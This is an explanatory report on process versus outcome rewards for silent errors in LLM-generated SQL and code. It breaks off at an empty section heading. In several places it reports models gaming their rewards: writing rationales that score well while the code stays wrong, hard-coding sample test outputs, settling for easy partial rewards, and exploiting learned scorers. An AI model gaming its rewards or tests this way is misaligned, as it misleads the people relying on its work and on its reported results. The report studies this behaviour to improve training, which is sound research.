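# Process rewards for catching silent errors in generated code and queries

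## Code that runs but is wrong, and what it means to reward a step

Large language models write computer programs from instructions in ordinary language. They also answer questions about data by translating them into queries in SQL, the standard language for databases, a task called text-to-SQL. In both tasks, the output can contain loud or silent errors. A loud error stops execution or raises an error message, as when a query names a table that does not exist. With a silent error, the code runs to the end without an error message but returns a wrong result that looks like a correct one.

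Developers improve these models partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, each answer gets a numerical score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The reward usually depends only on the final result, but developers can also reward intermediate choices, such as which tables a query joins, what a line of code does, or how the model explains its plan. The hypothesis is that scoring the faulty step itself should make silent errors rarer. However, a model may instead learn to write explanations that score well and code that does not follow them.

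### An order counted twice

A shop keeps two tables. The table `orders` has one row per order: order 1 is worth 100 and order 2 is worth 50. The table `payments` has one row per payment. The first customer paid in two instalments, so order 1 has two rows there, and order 2 has one. A manager asks for the total value of all orders with at least one payment. The answer is 150. A model writes:

```sql
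SELECT SUM(o.order_value)
FROM orders AS o
JOIN payments AS p ON p.order_id = o.order_id;
```

The query returns 250, with no error message. A join pairs each order with every payment that matches it, so the sum runs over three rows:

| order_id | order_value | payment_id |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 11 |
| 1 | 100 | 12 |
| 2 | 50 | 13 |

Models often write a rationale, a text that explains or plans the code. Here it might read: "The manager wants only orders with a payment, so I join orders to payments and sum the order value." This gives a good reason for using the payments table and describes the query accurately. The error comes from an unstated assumption that each order has at most one payment. So a rationale can match its code even when the answer is wrong.

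Comparing `COUNT(*)` with `COUNT(DISTINCT o.order_id)` reveals the error, because the joined table has three rows but only two orders have payments. The proper fix is to use the payments only as a filter, with `WHERE EXISTS`. `SUM(DISTINCT o.order_value)` also returns 150 on this data, but it gives the wrong total when two orders have the same value.

Database designers call this mistake a fan trap. *Grain Theory* (Karayannidis, 2026) explains why ordinary checks tend to miss it. In a small test sample where every order has exactly one payment, the join duplicates nothing and the total is right. A careful reader may also miss the fault, because the code does what its author intended. Only someone who knows roughly what the shop sold would recognise that 250 is too large. In a long chain of data transformations, the inflated figure may surface months later, far from the join that caused it.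 Karayannidis bases this argument on the structure of such queries and one anonymised production bug, not on a count of how often this happens.

### What silent errors look like

Researchers have counted silent errors, though under other names. *SQLens* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025), which describes a tool for detecting and repairing faulty queries, calls them semantic errors. Its running example, from the widely used text-to-SQL benchmark BIRD, asks how many of the clients who opened accounts at the Jesenik branch were women. The right answer is 26, but the model's query returned 0 because it spelled the branch in lower case and looked for the gender "Female" where the database stores "F". With both filters corrected, the query would still return 23, because it also matches client numbers against account numbers, which are unrelated. Somebody might double-check a result of 0, but probably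 not a result of 23.

Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, reuse the counts from *SQLens* for four text-to-SQL systems on the 1,534 development questions of BIRD:

| System | Accuracy | Wrong queries | Of these, semantic | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIN-SQL | 39.5% | 989 | 835 | 84% |
| Plain prompt | 59.1% | 684 | 589 | 86% |
| MAC-SQL | 60.0% | 631 | 601 | 95% |
| CHESS | 67.9% | 497 | 490 | 99% |

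The more accurate the system, the larger the share of its remaining errors that are silent. One likely reason is that loud errors are easier to remove, because the database reports them and the system can try again. This evidence comes from only four systems, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Newer models show the same imbalance in *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026). One model wrote 276 queries that ran but matched none of the reference queries, and 11 that failed to run. For another model, the counts were 177 and 6. The questions were deliberately ambiguous, however, so some mismatches reflect a third reading of the question rather than a mistake.

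The word "silent" has more than one meaning in this literature. *TAHOE* (2026) makes the same distinction between queries that the database rejects and queries that run but return incorrect data. Nair and colleagues, by contrast, use "silent" for a clumsy join that leaves the result unchanged. Such a query wastes time but returns the right answer, so this report does not count it as a silent error.

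Whether a fault is loud or silent also depends on where the code runs. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) classifies 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed, written by seven models in C, C++, Java and Rust. It leaves out programs with wrong output, since judging those requires knowing what the program should have done, but two of its findings still bear on silent errors. The first is that numeric overflow, where a result grows too large for its storage, made up 44% of the runtime errors in Rust and around 5% or less in the other three languages. Rust checks for overflow in its debug mode and halts, while in the others the program continues with a corrupted number. The second is that when models were given the error report from a crashed program and tried again, they produced a silent error more often than a working program, for every error type listed.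 Between 20% and 34% of the errors, depending on type, turned into programs that ran and gave wrong output, and fewer than 10% of any type became fully correct.

The error frequencies in older taxonomies of generated code are out of date because the models have long been superseded, but the examples are still instructive. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, sorted 557 wrong solutions to short Python tasks from six models and found that most of them compiled and ran. Nineteen passed every test and were still wrong. One of these, by GPT-3.5, converts a number to another base with a loop that runs while the number exceeds zero. Given zero, it returns an empty string instead of "0", and the benchmark contains no test with zero. Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*,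 examined 333 bugs, including one in which OpenAI's Codex model was asked to return a program's option flags as a string. It collected them correctly but then sorted them without being asked to. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes*, excluded syntax errors and divided the rest into 17 types. Misaligned or missing conditions accounted for about 30% and wrong mathematical knowledge for 14%, though these figures include crashes.

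For SQL, the classifications are more recent. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025) has nine main categories, 31 subcategories and 2,018 expert-annotated examples. *FALCON* (2026) also has nine categories. In its examples, a question about salaries leads to a query on the bonus column, a request for all employees of a department gets an added filter for active ones, and "rated higher than average" becomes a rating above 4, which is right only if the average is 4. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (2025) attributes about 40% of its semantic errors, a narrower class than silent errors as a whole, to wrong output columns or expressions, often a division with the wrong numerator or denominator. *UniQL* (2026) finds that wrong filters, values, tables and joins dominate in most database products, in queries whose overall structure is plausible.

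How much this matters depends on how much code models write and how much of it people read. Google's chief executive put the AI-generated share of the company's new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Google's engineers approve that code, and the share across the industry remains unmeasured, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found across 718 firms that review takes longer and more changes need revision with AI agents. A vendor of AI review tools sponsored a survey of 377 engineers and managers, in which 47% said that AI agents at their organisation review code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate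 Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that people review AI-written changes less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap vanishes once the analysis weights by contributor. At one company that had ordered a doubling of output, automated review replaced part of the human review and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). That is weak evidence about silent errors, because somebody has to notice a fault before reversing it. All these figures describe software development, and an analyst's one-off query usually leaves no comparable record.

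### Rewarding the result and rewarding a step

To reward an answer automatically, a training program needs something to compare it with. In text-to-SQL this is the gold query, a reference query that a person has written for the question. The program runs both queries on the same database and compares what comes back. Nair and colleagues write the usual reward as

$$R_{\text{exec}}(q) = \mathbb{1}\left[O(q, D) = O(q^*, D)\right],$$

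where $q$ is the model's query, $q^*$ the gold query, $D$ the database and $O$ the output. The reward is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they do not. The share of queries that earn a 1 is the execution accuracy, which is the figure that most text-to-SQL papers report. For ordinary programs, a set of tests takes the place of the gold query, and the program earns its reward by passing them. Both are outcome rewards: they depend on the final result only, and they are as good as the tests and gold queries behind them, some of which are weak or plainly wrong.

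In the shop example, the gold query returns 150 and the model's query returns 250, so the outcome reward is 0. But a query that misspells a table name or reads the wrong database column also gets 0, so the reward doesn't show that the error is in the join.

A process reward is given for an intermediate step, such as choosing the right tables or writing a join that leaves each order in the table only once. A simple rule can supply the reward, such as the comparison of row counts. When no simple rule can judge the step, developers train a second model, called a process reward model (PRM), to score it. A PRM typically receives the question and the solution up to a certain step and returns a number that can be read as the estimated probability that the step is sound. Given the shop's query, a good PRM would score the choice of tables high and the join low. To do this, it needs the information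 that an order can have several payments, which is in the data or a description of the tables but not in the text of the query.

Process rewards can raise execution accuracy, reduce silent errors, or improve faithfulness, which is how well the rationale matches the code. Accuracy can rise because the model stops misspelling table names, even if it double-counts orders as often as before. A model can also write the correct `WHERE EXISTS` filter under a rationale that describes a join. An experiment that measures only accuracy therefore doesn't show whether silent errors declined or faithfulness improved.

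### Training with a step score, and selecting with one

The usual training method in recent text-to-SQL work is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and each answer's reward counts only in comparison with the rest of its group. For rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

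that is, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

Suppose the model writes four queries for the manager's question. In the right half of the table, a process reward adds 0.5 to any query whose structure prevents it from counting an order twice.

| Query | Result | Outcome reward | Advantage | With step reward | Advantage |
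|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters with `EXISTS` | 150 | 1 | +1.73 | 1.5 | +1.63 |
| Joins and sums | 250 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.82 |
| Joins and sums, other wording | 250 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.82 |
| Filters with `EXISTS`, misspells `payments` | error | 0 | −0.58 | 0.5 | 0 |

The outcome reward treats the three failures as equally bad. The step reward shifts the penalty to the two queries that double-count and away from the one with sound logic and a typing mistake. The difference is greater when no query in the group succeeds. All outcome rewards are then 0, so no answer differs from the mean and the group gives no training signal, whereas step rewards can still separate better attempts from worse ones.

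The same arithmetic shows what can go wrong if the scorer reads the rationale instead of the query and gives 0.5 for stating that each order counts once. Suppose the second query's rationale adds that statement but the query keeps its join. Its result is still 250, but its advantage rises from −0.82 to −0.23, while the third query, equally wrong but without the statement, drops to −1.15. Training would favour adding the statement, even though it doesn't correct the query. Raising the measured reward without doing the task any better is known as reward hacking.

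Step scores have a second use that doesn't require training the model that writes the code. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers, a scorer ranks them, and the user sees only the top one. For the four queries above, a majority vote over results would pick 250, while a scorer that detects the faulty join would pick 150. The model has to generate N times as much text, and the method fails if none of the N answers is correct. Ranking also requires combining the step scores into one number per answer. If the three steps of a query score 0.90, 0.20 and 0.95, their average is 0.68 and their minimum is 0.20. The minimum seems the more natural choice for silent errors, because one bad join makes the total wrong even if every other step is correct, but it also lets a single mistaken low score push a correct answer down the ranking.

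### Which steps, and who labels them

Almost any intermediate product can serve as a step. In SQL, a step can be the choice of tables and columns, a join, or a single clause such as a filter or grouping. In ordinary programs, it can be a line or block of code. A model may also write a test plan, the tests themselves, or reasoning in prose before it writes the program. Some of these steps are easier to check than others. Running a join on a given database shows whether it duplicates rows, but checking a paragraph of reasoning requires reading it.

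Any PRM must learn from labelled steps, and people are the obvious source of labels, but they are slow. Wang and colleagues spent about 328 person-hours on 557 faulty solutions, or about 35 minutes each, and these were answers to short exercises. People also disagree: the two labellers in the study by Tambon and colleagues initially agreed on 258 of the 333 bugs. Both teams were classifying errors, not scoring steps, but labelling the steps of long queries is unlikely to take less work.

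A language model can act as judge instead. This is fast, but the judge may miss the same errors as the model it judges. Gong and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet review the queries it had written from a plain prompt and correct them where needed. It fixed 22 wrong queries but broke 21 correct ones.

Rollouts avoid the need for a judge. A program completes the solution several times from a given step and records how often the final result is correct. A step from which the model rarely recovers receives a low label. The last source of labels is deliberate corruption. Starting from the correct shop query, a script replaces the `EXISTS` filter with a join and labels that line as faulty. The location of the fault is certain and the labels take almost no effort to produce, but invented faults may not resemble the ones that models make. Also, on a database where every order has a single payment,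 the corrupted query still returns the right total, so a script that tests its corruptions on that database would discard this one as harmless.

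## What a reward for the final result catches and misses

A silent error gets an outcome reward of 0, like any other failure, if the gold query is correct and the database is varied, but the 0 doesn't show which step caused the error. When there are few tests, the database is small or the gold query is faulty, some silent errors get a 1, and training makes those errors more likely. Once the model is in use, there is no reference answer for computing the reward.

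### With a reliable reference

GRPO computes a single advantage for the whole answer, so when the shop's double-counting query earns a 0, training also lowers the probability of its correct parts, such as the choice of tables. But if another attempt at the same question succeeds, it probably uses the same tables. Because the advantages within a group add up to zero, the upward and downward adjustments to that choice then largely cancel. The successful query differs from the failures in its `EXISTS` filter, and the probability of that filter rises. An outcome reward can therefore teach a model to avoid a silent error without locating it, but this takes many samples and at least one success.

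### Wrong programs that pass their tests

A wrong program can pass all its tests, because they check it only on selected inputs. In 2023 the EvalPlus project added many generated tests to HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and some solutions that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. More recent audits cover SWE-bench, in which a model is given a real bug report from an open-source project and has to write a patch, a change to the project's code. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that engineers checked by hand.

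SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that those files may not cover everything a new patch affects, so a patch can pass them and still break something else. *UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to write additional tests and found 26 tasks in the Verified subset whose original tests were insufficient.

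*SWE-ABS* (2026) went further by strengthening the tests in two stages. It first identified the code each patch affects and generated tests to exercise it. Then it generated plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and wrote new tests to reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, or about 20%.

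The count of 2,184 silent errors is not exact, because the new tests can be wrong too. Before its main evaluation, SWE-ABS inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 with new tests that depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch, and revised or removed those tests. The count still depends on a judgement of what a correct patch must do. OpenAI found the same defect in the original tests when it audited 138 of the 500 tasks, with at least six reviews by experienced engineers for each. Some tests demanded one specific implementation or something the bug report never mentioned. OpenAI had picked tasks on which models gave inconsistent results, so its audit is weak evidence about the other 362. An outcome reward based on such tests penalises some correct programs as well as accepting wrong ones.

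Better tests help in training as well as in evaluation. The method for generating tests for competition problems in *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) raised precision (the share of accepted programs that are correct) by 11.2 percentage points and recall (the share of correct programs that are accepted) by 11.0 points. Models trained by reinforcement learning with the better tests also wrote better code. The number of tests is a poor guide to their quality. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) started from a collection with about 100 tests for each of 11,636 problems and found that many of the tests were similar. Tests built from faulty programs accepted fewer wrong solutions.

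*X-Coder* (2026) suggests that imperfect tests can still provide a useful reward. Its developers read 700 programs by a model they had trained with reinforcement learning and found 60 attempts to cheat, mostly by hard-coding the sample inputs and outputs. Of these, 59 failed every hidden test. About 5% of the individual test labels used in training were wrong, but the reward was the fraction of tests passed, so one bad label shifted it only slightly. Since all eight answers to a problem faced the same tests, part of the shift also cancelled out when GRPO compared them, unless the bad label favoured one kind of solution over another. However, hard-coded answers are easy to expose with any new input, while a program that fails only on zero passes unless a test uses zero.

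### Queries that match by coincidence

In text-to-SQL, one database usually takes the place of a whole test suite. Suppose the shop's manager asks which orders are worth more than 80. The gold query filters with `order_value > 80`, and the model writes `order_value >= 80`:

| order_id | order_value | Gold query (`> 80`) | Model's query (`>= 80`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | returned | returned |
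| 2 | 50 | left out | left out |

Both queries return order 1, so the wrong one earns the full reward. Only an order worth exactly 80 would separate them.

Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, built databases that contain such rows. They used the 1,034 development questions of Spider, an older text-to-SQL benchmark. For each gold query they generated about 94 near-copies, each with one change, such as a different number, comparison sign or column, or a missing clause. They then filled 1,000 databases per schema with random values, adding the constants from the gold query and close variants of them. From these they kept a small set that distinguished the gold query from its near-copies, with an average of 42 databases per question.

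Zhong and colleagues rescored 21 systems with these databases. Checking only on Spider's original database had overstated accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on average, and by 11.0 points on the hardest questions. Those systems are long obsolete, but current reward programs still often compare results on a single database. Better checking need not take much computation. Running the gold queries on the full suite took 75 minutes on one processor, compared with 1.2 minutes on the original databases, but a single database from the random generator gave the same verdicts on all 21 systems. Zhong and colleagues suggest this shortcut for training, where an occasional mistake is tolerable.

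*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) replaced random generation with a search. Its program translates the gold query and the model's query into logical constraints, and a solver looks for a database of at most five rows per table on which the results differ. The program then runs both queries on that database to confirm the difference. Under this check, the accuracy of ten recent systems on 1,533 BIRD questions fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. The leading system dropped from 71.3% to 58.8%.

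In one example, about male patients with Behcet's disease, one query counts patients and the other counts their examinations. Both happen to return 2 on BIRD's database, so comparing their results doesn't reveal the error, which is the same kind as the earlier confusion of orders with payments.

Probably fewer than a tenth of all answers are silent errors that earn a reward, because many mismatches are not the model's fault. Of the leading system's 1,094 passing queries, 207 differed from the gold query on some database. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of these mismatches by hand and found the model's query mainly at fault in only 26%. The question was ambiguous in 10%, and the gold query was at fault in most of the others. If the sample is representative, about 54 of the 207 mismatches, or one in twenty passing queries, were silent errors that BIRD's own check had accepted. This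 estimate is rough because the sample is small.

Tests on artificial databases can also reject acceptable queries. Zhong and colleagues note that a random generator may produce a basketball game in which team A has the higher score but the winner column names team B. Two queries that always return the same result on real data then return different results.

Some wrong queries pass because of how the check compares results, not by coincidence. BIRD's standard check treats each result as a set of rows, so it ignores how often a row appears. If the manager had asked for a list of paid orders instead of their total value, the faulty join would return order 1 twice and still earn a reward of 1. The check can't detect duplicated rows in a list, although it can detect the wrong totals they cause.

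Empty results also cause false matches. If the gold query returns no rows, a wrong query that also returns none, such as one with a misspelled filter value, earns the full reward. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, found many such gold queries in the training sets of BIRD and Spider. Before training, they removed these queries and those that ran for more than five seconds. Together, these filters removed about 1,400 examples from BIRD and 1,700 from Spider.

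### When the gold query is wrong

The people who write gold queries make the same mistakes as models. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough audit. For each example, an AI agent ran check queries against the database and wrote a report. SQL experts then reviewed every example the agent flagged and searched the same databases for similar faults. Other teams have audited BIRD too. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a 15-day review of the full development set, in which annotators looked for contradictions between the question, the hint and the query.

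| Audit | Benchmark | Examples | With an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcwise | BIRD Mini-Dev | 498 | 161 (32%) |
| Jin and colleagues | BIRD Mini-Dev | 498 | 263 (53%) |
| Jin and colleagues | Spider 2.0-Snow | 121 | 76 (63%) |
| *MCI-SQL* | BIRD development set | 1,534 | 412 (27%) |

These figures include ambiguous questions and wrong hints, and the audits used different criteria for errors. The reward depends most directly on the gold query. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) reports on two corrected versions of Mini-Dev by Arcwise. The version that also repairs questions and hints changes 26.5% of the gold queries, and the version that leaves them unchanged changes 16.1%. Jin and colleagues changed the gold queries for 41 of 100 questions sampled at random from the development set. So between about one in six and two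 in five gold queries need correction, depending on how strictly one reads the question.

Many of the faults would count as silent errors if a model had made them. *SALUS* (2026) lists 134 incorrect gold queries from BIRD, including one that returns only the first account when several satisfy the question. In four of the Spider 2.0-Snow examples, Jin and colleagues found that a join or similar operation had multiplied rows and the annotators had not removed the duplicates. The official answer in these cases is itself double-counted, so a model earns a 1 for making the same mistake and a 0 for counting correctly.

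Jin and colleagues corrected 48 of their 100 sampled questions and tested 16 systems on both versions. On average, 16.4 verdicts per system changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. CHESS's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, while that of a smaller model, SFT CodeS-15B, fell from 56% to 52%. In two cases, the smaller model had received credit for a count that left out the keyword `DISTINCT`, because the annotators had left it out too. Not every changed verdict exposes a silent error, because Jin and colleagues also reworded 19 of the questions. In six examples, they also had to add rows to the database, because a wrong query would otherwise still have matched the corrected one.

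The errors also distort comparisons between systems. Rankings on the 100 original questions correlated strongly with those on the full development set (0.85) but only weakly with those on the corrected questions (0.32). A difference of two or three points on BIRD is therefore weak evidence that one training method is better than another.

The problem is worse for training than for evaluation because, as *Human-Level Text-to-SQL* notes, BIRD's training set has no large public correction. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studied how these real annotation errors affect training and concluded that they are destructive. It tested the trained models on the corrected Mini-Dev questions so that faulty test questions could not distort the comparison.

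Process rewards can have the same problem. One type compares the structure of the model's query with that of the gold query instead of running both, but it still needs the gold SQL, as *Reward Blindness* points out, so any faulty join in the gold query distorts the reward. An execution gate, which gives a process reward only if the final code passes the tests, still allows rewards for code with errors that the tests miss.

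### In use, without a reference

An analyst who already had the gold query would not need the model, so a system in use has to judge its answers without a gold query.

One substitute is agreement, where the model writes several queries and the system returns the most common result. This helps only a little. With eight queries per question, the accuracy of Yao and colleagues' largest model on BIRD's development set rose from 70.5% to 71.2%. Voting removes occasional slips but not an error that most of the queries share, as in the shop example.

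Another substitute is an outcome reward model (ORM), which developers train on answers labeled right or wrong and which then estimates whether a new answer is right. Like a PRM, it needs no reference when in use. But its training labels come from the same tests and gold queries, so a wrong answer that passed by coincidence is labeled right.

### The case for rewarding only the result

Weak references are a reason to improve the references, not necessarily to add process rewards. Some of the most successful training runs used no process rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training with GRPO and two simple rules, one rewarding correct answers and the other rewarding the required format. For programming problems, a correct answer meant code that passed a set of tests. On tasks with checkable answers, the company used no learned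 reward models for outcomes or steps. It had found that models learn to exploit such reward models in long training runs, and that retraining the reward models takes computing power and complicates the process.

DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the project but dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, lists the reasons: general reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps, it is hard to check whether a single step is correct, and a learned step scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

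DeepSeek-R1 performed well for its time, solving 65.9% of the programming problems in the LiveCodeBench benchmark, compared with 36.2% for DeepSeek's previous model. This shows that outcome rewards can work well, but it doesn't show what good process rewards would have added. DeepSeek's objections also apply less to SQL than to general reasoning, because a join is a well-defined step and a program can check, without a learned scorer, whether it multiplies rows. DeepSeek did add one rule-based reward for the reasoning text itself, based on the share of words in the intended language. The text became easier to read, but performance dropped slightly.

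Yao and colleagues make the same case for SQL. Their reward has three levels:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the result matches that of the gold query,} \\ 0.1 & \text{if the query runs but the result is wrong,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Their largest model reached 71.8% on BIRD's test set. According to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, this put it first among single models when it came out in May 2025. Yao and colleagues also compared their method with three systems that use more complex rewards, starting from the same base models. The figures are accuracies on BIRD's development set:

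| Rival system | Base model | Rival | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-SQL | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 64.2% | 66.5% |
| Think2SQL | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.1% | 63.9% |
| SQL-R1, with voting | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 63.1% | 64.8% |
| SQL-R1, with voting | OmniSQL-7B | 66.6% | 69.4% |

The simple reward scores higher each time, but this is limited evidence about process rewards, because only Reasoning-SQL rewards anything like an intermediate choice, namely the tables and columns in the query. SQL-R1 adds points for length, syntax and format, and Think2SQL gives partial credit for a partly correct result. The rivals' figures also come from their own papers, and the training data was filtered differently. Small differences like these matter, since a better prompt format alone raised accuracy from 67.9% to 70.5% in Yao and colleagues' experiments, a larger gain than the margin over Reasoning-SQL.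 They also tried finer-grained rewards and saw "lazy" behaviour, in which the model settled for easy partial rewards, but they give no figures. The outcome-only baselines in Reward-SQL and CAPER, two systems with step rewards for SQL, provide a more direct test.

The middle level of the reward can encourage silent errors. Suppose that all four queries for a question are wrong, and three of them run while the fourth misspells a table name. The rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so it doesn't matter that 0.1 is a small bonus. The three silent errors each get an advantage of +0.58 and the loud error gets −1.73. Training therefore makes the silent errors more likely, and execution accuracy can't reveal this effect. If one of the four queries is correct and another fails to run, the two silent errors each get −0.49 and the loud one gets −0.74, so training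 discourages both kinds. The problem is therefore confined to questions that the model never solves, which are probably the ones where silent errors are most common.

Learned outcome scorers (ORMs) can also match or beat PRMs at selecting an answer. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared four scorers across 14 domains. The discriminative ORM and PRM, which output only a score, performed about equally. The other two, which were generative, wrote an assessment before scoring. The generative ORM was the most reliable of the four and improved results in every domain, while the generative PRM was not competitive.

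The study attributes this weakness to step labels from a language model, whose mistakes accumulate over long solutions. The PRM also had trouble with solutions that contain an error and later correct it. The result is therefore evidence against PRMs with noisy labels, but it doesn't show how well they work when each step is actually checked to produce its label. It also comes from using the PRM to choose among finished answers, so it doesn't show what happens when the scores are used to train the model.

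### Right answers with wrong reasoning

The comparisons so far measure final answers. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, also measured how often correct final answers came from faulty reasoning. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. For each of ten variants, human raters read 200 solutions with correct final answers and marked any wrong step. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a learned scorer picked one.

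| Training | Selection | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for final answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then ORM as reward | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then PRM as reward | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

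In the first two rows, the final answers are almost equally good, but the model trained only on final answers reasons wrongly far more often. In one solution, it calculates how many face masks a man uses in two days. It writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies by 2 and gets the correct answer, 12. A reward for the final answer gives this solution the same score as a sound one.

The raters often disagreed. If a solution counts as faulty only when both raters objected, the figures for the first two rows are 7.9% and 4.8%. If one objection is enough, they are 31.7% and 18.0%. The first row's figure is higher either way, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

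The "process" method in the second row imitates complete human solutions and does not reward individual steps. The last two rows are a closer test of process rewards, because both models started from imitation and then trained against a learned scorer. The PRM has no advantage there. Uesato and colleagues explain this by what the ORM had learned. Its training labels recorded only whether the final answer was right, yet its scores agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time and with those labels only 77% of the time. Recognising a sound step was apparently easier for the ORM than working out the answer.

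They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to a right answer. The audits of BIRD show that wrong steps often do lead to a right answer in SQL. An ORM trained on a database where every order has one payment gets no signal that the join is faulty. A solved exercise keeps its correct answer despite a wrong step, but a company may run the same query again next month, when a customer has paid in instalments, and get a wrong result.

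Uesato and colleagues conclude that outcome feedback is appropriate where success can be measured reliably and completely, and that process feedback is appropriate elsewhere. A numerical answer in mathematics meets that standard, but a matching query result on one small database doesn't.

Scorers can also be used to choose which problems a model should decline, which doesn't require a reference answer. When a model trained on human solutions could decline the 30% of problems with the lowest PRM scores, the share of wrong final answers among the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, or to about a fifth. For a model trained only on final answers, it fell to about a third.

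## Rewarding individual lines of a program

The most obvious step in an ordinary program is a line of code. Researchers label lines using tests, deliberately damaged programs, or tools that inspect code.

### Finding the faulty line by finishing the program

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, get their labels from rollouts. They cut a program off after a given line and have the model complete it up to 20 times. The partial program counts as correct if any completion passes all the tests, and as incorrect if all 20 fail. A binary search then finds the first line after which no completion passes.

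The shop's total can serve as an example. In this Python version, `orders` maps each order number to its value, and `payments` lists the order number of every payment:

```python
def paid_total(orders, payments):     # line 1
    total = 0                         # line 2
    for order_id in payments:         # line 3
        total += orders[order_id]     # line 4
    return total                      # line 5
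```

The function returns 250 instead of 150, and a test with an order paid in two instalments rejects it. The search could then run as follows:

1. The middle of lines 1 to 5 is line 3, so the model receives lines 1 to 3. One completion continues with `total += orders.pop(order_id, 0)`, which removes each order as it counts it. This version returns 150 and passes, so the search moves on to lines 4 and 5.
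2. The model receives lines 1 to 4. All 20 completions fail, so line 4 is the first line after which no completion passes.
3. Lines 1 to 3 get the label +1, and lines 4 and 5 get −1. Line 5 is harmless, but by then no completion has saved the program.

The search checked two partial programs instead of five. For a program of 100 lines, it needs at most seven checks, or 140 completions instead of 2,000. This works because if a partial program can be completed correctly, so can the same program cut off at any earlier line. However, 20 completions may miss a rare correct ending, and the search then labels all the later lines −1 without checking them.

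### What a rollout label measures

Suppose one completion in step 2 had added `orders[order_id] = 0` below line 4. This sets an order's value to zero after counting it, so a second instalment adds nothing and the function returns 150. Line 4 would then get +1, the search would move on to line 5, and the only line with a −1 would be `return total`. The +1 means only that the model found a correct ending from this point, not that the line is justified.

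Because one success is enough, the rule is lenient. If the model repairs a particular faulty line in only 10% of its completions, and the completions are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

So the faulty line would usually be labelled correct. On hard problems, sound lines are sometimes labelled faulty. If only 5% of completions from a sound partial program succeed, all 20 fail with probability $0.95^{20}$, about 36%.

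*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error in mathematics by comparing labels from eight completions per step with human labels for 3,400 solutions. On problems a model rarely solved, its completions tended to place the first error too early. On problems it usually solved, the location was often roughly right but tended to be too late, because the model had repaired the mistake. Ding and colleagues conclude that a PRM trained on such labels estimates the completing model's chance of reaching the answer, not whether the step is correct. The same applies to code and to the tree-search labels that some text-to-SQL systems use.

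Any gap in the tests also carries over to the rollout labels. If each order in the tests has a single payment, the five-line function passes and all its lines get +1. In other programs too, any completion that double-counts orders would pass and make the lines before it look correct. Dai and colleagues think wrong code is unlikely to pass all of a problem's tests, so they use the PRM more to help the model explore than to verify steps. The weak tests described in the previous section cast doubt on that assumption.

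### Training with line scores

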